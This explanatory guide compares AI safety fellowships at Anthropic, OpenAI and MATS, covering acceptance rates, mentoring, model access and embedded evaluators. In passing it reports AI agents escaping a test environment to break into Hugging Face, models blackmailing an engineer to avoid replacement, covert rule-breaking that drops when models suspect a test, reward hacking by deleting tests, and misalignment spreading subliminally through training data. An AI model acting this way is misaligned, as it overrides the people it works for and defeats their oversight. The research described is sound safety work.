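The best public figures on acceptance rates come from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. It reports that 32 people took part in Anthropic's autumn 2025 cohort, out of more than 2,000 applications, or at most 1.6 per cent. It puts the acceptance rate for MATS in summer 2026 at about 5 per cent and estimates that other full-time, paid fellowships accept between 3 and 10 per cent of applicants.

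Anthropic's figure counts people who took part, and some applicants may have turned down an offer. If ten did, Anthropic made 42 offers and the offer rate could have been as high as 2.1 per cent. The figure is also more than a year old. Anthropic has now had over 200 fellows, so the programme must have expanded a lot since that cohort of 32. Applications have probably increased too, since the stipend has risen and more people have heard of the programme. The current rate could therefore be higher or lower than 1.6 per cent.

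Acceptance rates are also a poor guide to any one person's chances. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, which adds weak applications to the total. A strong candidate who applies to five fellowships is counted five times but can take only one full-time place. The acceptance rate for people who are fluent in Python and have done good research must be well above the average, though nobody has published it.

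The roadmap estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted by a full-time, paid fellowship has at least one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or an equivalent achievement. The labs say applicants need no publications, and people without papers can still apply and sometimes get in, but they compete against many people who have them. The estimate is weaker evidence than the application counts because it isn't based on data about fellows' publications.

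Beginners often work their way up through easier programmes. The roadmap recommends short courses first, then part-time, remote research fellowships that people can do alongside a job. The largest of these, SPAR, accepted about 20 per cent of people who applied to three to five of its projects in autumn 2025. A part-time fellow may finish with a first paper and a referee who knows the field, which help when applying to Anthropic or OpenAI. SPAR does not pay its fellows, so this route is easier for people who can afford to work for free.

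Most applicants never get a full-time fellowship. In Anthropic's autumn 2025 round alone, nearly 2,000 applications, and possibly more, were unsuccessful. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organisers should use rejection letters to point people towards training or a more suitable programme, because motivated people may otherwise give up on AI safety altogether. This would take little effort, particularly for Constellation, which sees applications for three fellowships. OpenAI promised to notify only successful applicants, so some of the others may never have been told they were rejected.

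### What is known about OpenAI's first cohort

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of applications, the size of the cohort or the names of the fellows, so nobody outside OpenAI and Constellation can calculate an acceptance rate or check whether OpenAI chose people from as many fields as it invited.

Scholars World lists 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, which allows a rough guess at the cohort's size. If each of them took one or two fellows, the cohort would have 16 to 32 members. The true number could easily fall outside that range, because some may have taken nobody and others a small group. If OpenAI received 2,000 applications, as Anthropic did in autumn 2025, a cohort of 16 to 32 would mean an acceptance rate of 0.8 to 1.6 per cent.

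The fellows' names and research topics should start to appear when they publish their work, but only OpenAI or Constellation can say how many people applied.

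## Who supervises the research, and who chooses the question?

The research question in these programmes usually comes from a mentor, and the fellow adapts it. Anthropic and MATS have explained how they match fellows with mentors and projects, while OpenAI has said little about it. OpenAI fired two of its potential mentors in the fellowship's third week.

### How fellows and mentors find each other

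At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Anthropic planned for its first cohort to start in mid-March 2025 and choose projects that month, so fellows had about two weeks at most to settle on one.

The choice is limited because Anthropic wants empirical projects that fit its own research priorities, so someone who arrives with a detailed plan needs a mentor whose pitch comes close to it. On balance, this probably helps most newcomers, because it is hard to find an important question that one person can answer in four months, and an experienced mentor can quickly rule out many bad ones. But Anthropic's staff decide which projects are on offer, which affects how independent the research can be.

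MATS applicants know more in advance, because they apply to a stream with named mentors. The Google DeepMind stream lists 22 examples of possible projects, such as testing whether a model can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Shortly before the programme starts, the mentors send fellows the actual project list, with a primary mentor for each project. Fellows have time to question the mentors before ranking the projects, and they can name preferred teammates or mentors. They could still get their second or third choice.

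OpenAI staff also mentor fellows through MATS. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* gives a tentative list of 18 mentors and describes fellows as "matched to mentors based on fit". Sharing a specific interest with one or two mentors counts for more than having a broad interest in AI safety. Most fellows in this stream then work on a project within a mentor's existing research.

OpenAI has published much less about its fellowship. In its announcement, OpenAI promised that fellows would work closely with mentors, but it did not say who proposes the projects, whether fellows can rank mentors, or what happens if a pairing goes badly. Scholars World names the 16 potential mentors but does not describe their research. Since applicants have their final interview with potential mentors, OpenAI probably does at least some of the matching before making offers.

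The MATS stream is the best public clue to how the rest works. Nine of the fellowship's 16 potential mentors are also on the MATS list, and the two programmes describe a good candidate in nearly the same words and ask for similar kinds of output. If those nine mentors supervise fellows the same way in both programmes, an OpenAI fellow joins research that a mentor has already begun. But the OpenAI fellowship lasts 21 weeks, compared with 12 for the main MATS programme, so a mentor can more easily let a fellow develop an original idea.

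The amount of supervision fellows get is also hard to compare. DeepMind's mentors at MATS offer guidance every week and expect fellows to run experiments and make most small decisions on their own. Astra fellows also have weekly mentoring, and Constellation adds research managers, who help fellows keep projects on track through individual meetings, office hours and online chat. OpenAI promises "ongoing" mentorship and Anthropic promises "close" mentorship, but neither specifies the hours. An applicant who interviews with an OpenAI mentor may want to ask how often they would meet, especially if the applicant plans to work remotely.

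### What fellows can work on

The table compares the research areas in OpenAI's April announcement with those in Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort. OpenAI did not define its terms, so some of the explanations are interpretations.

| Research area | What it involves | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Making models hold to their rules when users try to trick them | Yes | Yes |
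| Oversight of AI agents | Supervising systems that carry out long tasks on their own | Yes, as "agentic oversight" | Yes, partly under "AI control" |
| Scalable oversight | Using AI to help people check work they could not judge alone | Not named | Yes |
| Severe misuse | Preventing the most harmful uses, such as major cyberattacks | Yes | Partly, under AI security |
| Safety evaluation | Testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Yes | Not named |
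| Scalable mitigations | Building safeguards that still work as models and their use grow | Yes | Not named |
| Privacy-preserving methods | Detecting harm without exposing users' data | Yes | Not named |
| Ethics | Studying how AI systems and their makers ought to behave | Yes | Not named |
| Model organisms | Planting a flaw in a model in order to study it | Not named | Yes |
| Interpretability | Examining the computations inside a model | Not named | Yes |
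| Model welfare | Asking whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | Not named | Yes |

The lists overlap most on robustness and on supervising AI agents. Anthropic uses the term "AI control" for methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. For example, in one MATS project with OpenAI mentors, a coding agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limited permissions. When the agent asks for more access, a second AI system approves or denies the request. Researchers can test whether the two systems collude, what the agent does after a refusal, and whether the second system makes better decisions than a person.

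The OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships differ less on safety evaluation than the table suggests. Anthropic included tests for dangerous capabilities among its first cohort's topics, and researchers need some kind of test to show that a safety method works. Both companies also say their lists of topics are incomplete.

OpenAI's list looks more distinctive on ethics and privacy. These areas suit the social scientists and privacy specialists it invited to apply, and at least one potential mentor, Chloé Bakalar, has relevant experience as Meta's former chief ethicist. The MATS stream includes a related technical topic, privacy-preserving embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. If a monitor could spot signs of misuse in the numbers alone, nobody would have to read the user's messages.

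OpenAI's announcement does not mention interpretability, although one of the 16 mentors, Tom Dupré la Tour, specialises in it and MATS lists it as a field for two others. An applicant who relied on the announcement alone might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI did not want interpretability projects. The mentors' names were a better guide than the priority areas, but applicants had to look up each mentor's work themselves.

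Model welfare is the clearest example of a subject only Anthropic offers. It does not appear in OpenAI's announcement or among the projects OpenAI staff propose at MATS. Someone who wants to study whether AI systems can suffer would do better to apply to Anthropic, or to a MATS stream with a mentor in that field.

OpenAI's staff seem open to less technical work too, at least through MATS. They suggest conceptual projects on concentration of power, on AI systems that do AI research, and on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Strong writing and analysis can substitute for machine-learning experience on these projects. OpenAI asked its own fellows for empirically grounded work, so a purely conceptual proposal was probably riskier for its fellowship.

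### Anthropic's fellows who work on capabilities

When Anthropic launched its programme in 2024, its mentors led only AI safety projects. Some projects in its newer reinforcement-learning and systems workstreams make models more capable rather than safer.

Suppose a fellow builds a training environment in which a model practises fixing software bugs and earns a reward whenever the program passes its tests. This makes the model a better programmer. If the model learns to delete the tests it cannot pass, and the fellow redesigns the rewards to stop it, that work is much closer to safety research, although it uses the same tools and perhaps the same code. Systems research is also hard to classify, because faster training makes safety experiments cheaper but also makes all other training cheaper, including that of Anthropic's next model.

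Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows directly. This makes sense because a nonprofit with Constellation's aims would have trouble explaining why it was helping a company build more powerful models.

The name "safety fellowship" now fits only part of Anthropic's programme. Anthropic still calls it a programme "for AI safety research" when it recruits through its alignment blog, which is fair for the tracks it advertises there. But an employer or funder who sees "Anthropic Fellow" on a CV needs to ask which workstream it was, because the title doesn't show whether the person studied deceptive models or made training run faster. Applicants who care about the difference should check too, because a reinforcement-learning project may or may not be safety research.

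The name fits OpenAI's fellowship better because all of its priority areas concern safety or ethics, but some of the work the company's safety staff do also improves products. Their MATS projects include training a model's personality and building safety research into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A coding agent that asks permission before doing something risky is safer, and companies are more likely to buy it.

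### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about two weeks after the fellowship began. Scholars World lists Korbak and Wang among the fellowship's potential mentors, and Constellation names both as fellowship mentors. Korbak was also on the MATS list. Balesni is on none of the three lists.

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor AI systems by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

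Two of the three, Korbak and Balesni, had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious security incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

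OpenAI probably fired the three safety researchers between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI confirmed the departures that day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In a statement on Friday 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said it had parted ways with the three "last week". The firings are easy to misdate because the Associated Press story that ABC News published as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) opens with the 9 October statement, although it credits the Journal with reporting them first.

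OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Journal's sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI later told the public broadcaster NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR, 2026). The company denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns.

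The researchers published their own account on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and in posts on X. Each described a different reason for being fired:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the three added that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
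- **Balesni** said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. The letter describes her opening a sensitive message by accident and reporting it to the executive within minutes.

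The researchers also denied leaking information for an article about OpenAI's Astra model that The Information, a technology news site, published on 1 September. The article raised concerns that the model might be harder for people to monitor. The researchers said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

The researchers' account is more detailed but not necessarily complete. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals in public, and OpenAI may have evidence it has not released. Wang's case also fits OpenAI's claim that the problem went beyond dealings with evaluators, because both sides accept that the email was an issue, though they disagree about how serious it was. But OpenAI has not publicly identified a document that any of the three shared improperly or a rule that any of them broke. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over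 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave no specific reasons. METR, which would know what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access, make sure people can still monitor its models, and support open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The researchers also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, because they feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed.

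The effect on the fellows is unknown. Neither the Associated Press report nor the researchers' letter mentions the fellowship, and Korbak and Wang were potential mentors who may not have taken on a fellow. If either had, that fellow would have needed a new supervisor with about 18 of the 21 weeks left. That is enough time to recover, but a project built around one mentor's research could still lose weeks.

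A fellow working with Korbak would have been easier to place with another mentor than one working with Wang. Four of the other potential mentors work on AI control and monitoring, as Korbak does, according to their MATS profiles. Wang works on safety cases, which are a more specialised topic, and among the OpenAI mentors with MATS profiles, only Korbak mentions having worked on them.

Fellows with other mentors could also be affected. Because they have no internal access, they depend on their mentors to tell them which ideas the company has already tried and which problems matter most. A mentor who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information may share less.

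## Which models and internal systems can fellows use?

OpenAI's fellows can use the company's released models but not its internal systems. Anthropic's safety fellows also work mainly with public APIs and models that anyone can download. Anthropic gives more access to people on its two senior placements, but both companies reserve their deepest access for outside evaluators, who are not fellows.

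### Degrees of access

Most outsiders use a commercial model through its API, sending text to the company's servers and receiving the model's reply. They can't see the calculations behind the reply, and the company often shows only a summary of any chain of thought the model produces before answering. API credits let researchers run more tests, but each test gives them the same kind of information.

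Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour they want, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer can query the copy but never receives its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Companies usually offer fine-tuning for only some models and can reject examples that break their rules.

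Researchers can download an open-weight model's published weights, examine its internals, and alter or retrain it in any way they can afford. They can also keep the exact version they studied, whereas a company may update or retire a model on its API during a study. The main drawback is that the strongest GPT and Claude models are not open-weight, and open-weight models tend to be less capable.

Only a lab can grant the remaining kinds of access. It can let outsiders test an unreleased model or a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training. It can also give them the weights of its closed models or internal resources such as training data, monitoring records and the software its researchers use to run tests.

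Access to an unreleased frontier model can be more limited than access to an open-weight one. A tester may only be able to send prompts to the unreleased model, while someone with an open-weight model can inspect every calculation in it.

### What each programme provides

Besides API credits, OpenAI promises its fellows "other resources as appropriate." Fellows have no internal access, so they can't use training data, monitoring records or the weights of closed models. They may still be able to use unreleased models, because OpenAI could provide one through an API. The company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, and the GPT-5 tests covered subjects including deception and offensive hacking. A fellow whose project needs an early model could reasonably ask for one, but OpenAI has not promised to provide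 it.

Anthropic told its first cohort that every project would use publicly available APIs and open-source models. It now describes these as the fellows' main tools. A safety fellow at Anthropic therefore usually has no more access to Claude than a paying customer. The two lab-run fellowships are very similar in this respect.

The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship offers more access, with both frontier Claude models and Anthropic's internal evaluation tooling. Anthropic expects some of these fellows to design reinforcement learning environments. The Residency also offers work with frontier models. "Frontier" could mean the best released models or unreleased ones, so applicants who need unreleased models may want to ask.

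A philosopher who has never worked on AI safety can use internal tools that most safety fellows can't, probably because the philosopher's job is to test and improve Claude, which is hard to do from outside. Safety fellows aim to publish, and other researchers can more easily repeat a study that relies on public models.

The nonprofits have no closed frontier models to share, but they can pay for a lot of computing. MATS offers residents a research compute budget with no preset cap and advisers from frontier companies, according to its *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. A resident could use that budget to study a very large open-weight model, but it would not give them access to Claude's internals.

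### Three projects at each level

The table shows what a researcher could do with each kind of access in three typical safety projects.

| Access | Benchmark of how agents follow instructions | Study of a model's activations | Test of whether a training change makes a frontier model more honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Yes | No | Only by comparing released versions |
| API with credits | Yes, on a larger scale | No | As above, with more tests |
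| Fine-tuning through the API | Yes, including modified copies | No | Partly, by retraining a finished model |
| Open-weight models | Yes, for open models | Yes, for open models | Only on a less capable model |
| Unreleased models | Yes, before release | Not with prompts alone | Yes, if the lab supplies versions with and without the change |
| Closed weights and internal tools | Yes, with records of real use | Yes, for frontier models | Yes, with a check of the training data |

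**The benchmark** needs the least access. Suppose a fellow writes 500 office tasks, each with an instruction such as "do not email anyone outside the company", and runs every task ten times on five models. At an illustrative 50 cents each, the 25,000 runs would cost $12,500, which is within one month's compute budget at either lab. Anthropic fellows did something similar when they tested whether 16 frontier models in simulated companies would turn to harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

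A model can behave differently through the API than in an agent the company sells, because the company may add hidden instructions and extra safeguards to the agent. The fellow could buy the agent and test it too. But only the company's records show how often the agent ignores instructions in real use, and the company would be reluctant to share them because they contain customers' data.

**The interpretability study** depends on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A fellow might want to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. They would feed it several thousand of each, record the activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. They would then test the probe on statements about other topics. If it still worked, they could alter the activations and see whether the model's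 answers changed, which would be evidence that the model uses this information.

All of this work requires recording a model's activations, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Fellows can do it with an open-weight model and a few rented GPUs. Anthropic's fellows have also released a method for tracing how a model reaches an output, which others can use on supported open models.

The fellow can't establish whether the probe would work on GPT or Claude. A mentor could get round this by running the fellow's code on a closed model and passing back only summary results. OpenAI's announcement does not cover that arrangement, and after the October dismissals a mentor would be wise to get written permission first.

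**The honesty test** is the hardest to do from outside the company. To do it properly, a researcher trains two copies of one checkpoint, one with the change and one without, and compares them on questions that were in neither copy's training data. Comparing last year's released model with this year's is a poor substitute, because the company will have changed many other things. Fine-tuning through the API allows a fairer comparison, but it only shows the effect of adding the change to a finished model.

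A fellow could usefully run the whole experiment on an open-weight model, and a lab might then try the method itself. But a more capable model may be better at recognising a test and behaving well only during it, so success on the open-weight model would not show that the method works on a more capable one.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as a stress test of training meant to prevent scheming. The training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Someone limited to the public API could have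 used the original o3 but not the retrained version, and could not have seen the raw reasoning of either.

### How much can outsiders learn from queries?

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in January 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. "Black-box" access means an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. An auditor can show that a model misbehaves by finding one bad answer, but can't rule out misbehavior however many good answers the model gives.

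Statistics can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. If a researcher draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day could still fail in 300 of them. The calculation assumes that the prompts resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way under test as it does in use.

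Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who have a model's weights can do much better. They can calculate which small changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also look for warning signs in the activations, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that don't normally appear. Casper and colleagues also asked companies to share information about training data, methods and internal test results, which would help auditors work out why a model fails.

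The argument has since widened to include when outsiders can examine a model, as well as how deeply. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that a company can run a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, which no one can check by querying an API.

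Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) raised a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If evaluators see the evidence in private and publish only a verdict, everyone else has to trust their judgement, and the field can't develop shared standards. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

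Both sides have a good case, but mostly for different kinds of research. Query-only access is a serious handicap for an auditor, who has to judge whether a particular frontier model is safe. Fellows more often develop a method or demonstrate that a problem exists. A public model is often good enough for that, and it lets anyone who doubts the result repeat the experiment, which is the advantage Cotra wants.

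### Why the labs restrict access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards, for example, would help people misuse the model. Other information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

Security is another reason to limit access, especially to weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals. Each additional person with access adds an account that a hacker could break into.

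These concerns apply strongly to fellows, who stay for a few months, may join a competitor afterwards and can work from home. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fellows also share a research centre. Neither company is likely to let fellows download closed weights to their own laptops.

But the labs have options between that and no internal access. A fellow could work on a company computer in a secure room, with permission to use one checkpoint but not to copy it. In 2024, Casper and colleagues suggested secure facilities and legal agreements for auditors, and OpenAI now provides on-site devices to some outside evaluators. Cost and staff time may be bigger obstacles for a fellowship than security, since each new fellow needs vetting and supervision.

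One benefit of the restriction for fellows is that, if they never see confidential information, the company has much less to remove from their papers.

### Credits without a fellowship

Researchers who only need to query a model can get API credits without a fellowship. OpenAI gives them out through its Researcher Access Program, and Anthropic does so through its External Researcher Access Program, which supports work on safety and alignment. Neither program includes a stipend or a mentor, but recipients can keep their jobs, live anywhere the company offers its API and choose their own research questions.

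At 50 cents a run, OpenAI's maximum grant of $1,000 in credits would pay for only 2,000 runs, enough to test one model on the 500-task benchmark four times. That is a reasonable pilot study, and a good pilot would strengthen a fellowship application.

Credits also don't exempt a researcher from the company's usage rules. Many safety tests require asking for harmful output, and a researcher who does so can trigger the company's misuse filters and lose the account. It is safer to describe the tests in the application and get permission before running them.

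### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a lab under an agreed scope and can see far more than fellows. This access grew out of more limited arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and private information about how they monitored AI. The companies also approved what private information METR could disclose.

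After the Hugging Face attack, both labs promised outside evaluators more access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR such access, and OpenAI named its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms.

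| Assessor | Works inside | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
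| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and cheating | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected tests | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
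| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR has the strongest position, at Anthropic, where six of its staff work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company can't veto their conclusions. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's verdict and know that they can't check it, which is close to the situation that worried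 Cotra.

OpenAI's rules are tighter. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there. They can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

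Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December 2026. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

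The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important of Transluce's restrictions. At least one of the models Transluce will test is internal-only. If that model were the most deceptive of the group, the committee would learn this but the public would not. Yet Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise from internal use.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors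 can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access falls short of the pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since it analyses models mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can improve them. That work would still be valuable for safety, but the public should not expect the same scrutiny from Goodfire as from METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access and free use of models.

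OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of the principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies commonly ask the same of people who find security flaws. A delay makes sense when early publication would help attackers, but it makes less sense when the public could use the finding to judge whether OpenAI should be running a model at all.

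Fellows could not easily take on this role, even with the same access. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and a fellow lives on the company's stipend. Someone who wants to examine a lab's internal systems as an outsider would do better to look for a job at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, though OpenAI would still have to approve them before they could start.

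## What have fellows produced?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's first fellows are 12 weeks into a 21-week programme that ends on 5 February 2027, so it is too early to judge their research. No paper, benchmark or dataset from the cohort appears to be public, though a fellow could have posted a paper without mentioning the fellowship.

Most of the evidence about lab-run fellowships therefore comes from Anthropic. The company uses all four projects below to advertise its programme, so they are probably better than a typical fellow's work.

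### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one AI model on text that another has written. Anthropic's fellows asked whether the second model can pick up traits that the text never mentions. They found that it can, and called the effect subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues published the original paper in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

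1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model is fine-tuned only on numbers, yet it often names cats more than it did before. Anthropic says misalignment can spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering. A developer who checks training data for harmful content could therefore find none and miss the problem.

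The original paper reported a reliable effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the effect appeared for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

Nief and colleagues found the effect with more animals, but it was fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank controls how many weights are added. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named them in 50.4 per cent at rank 32 but only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

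It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The researchers had trained the student with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. When they switched to one that identified it as ChatGPT, the rank-32 figure fell to about 20 per cent.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Their evidence is good for small open models, but it doesn't settle the question for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Many developers use LoRA, so an effect that depends on it could still cause problems in practice. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another group that saw the effect only with low-rank training and regarded this as a clue to how the effect works.

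Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that the signal comes from the few numbers where the teacher and the student would have made different choices. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which ignoring those numbers during training removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes in its title that the student instead learns a steering vector, a consistent push on a model's internal activations.

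Later work has also changed one of the original conclusions. Anthropic still tells applicants that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a shared base gives the most consistent results, but traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student may also move towards colours related to its teacher's favourite, a change that a test for only the teacher's exact trait would miss.

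At least five papers on subliminal learning appeared between June and October 2026. Its cause is still unsettled, but the fellows found a question that many other researchers thought worth studying.

### Agentic misalignment

An AI agent shows agentic misalignment when it acts on a motive of its own against the people it works for. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic had seen this behavior in Claude Opus 4. The model learned from a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer replaced it.

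In their study, the fellows tested whether other companies' models would do the same by putting 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, through similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death.

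These figures are evidence that several companies' safety training had failed to rule out blackmail, but they do not predict how often agents will blackmail people at work. The researchers deliberately gave the models only two options, failing at their goal or doing harm, and they called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". A real agent could usually object or ask somebody for help.

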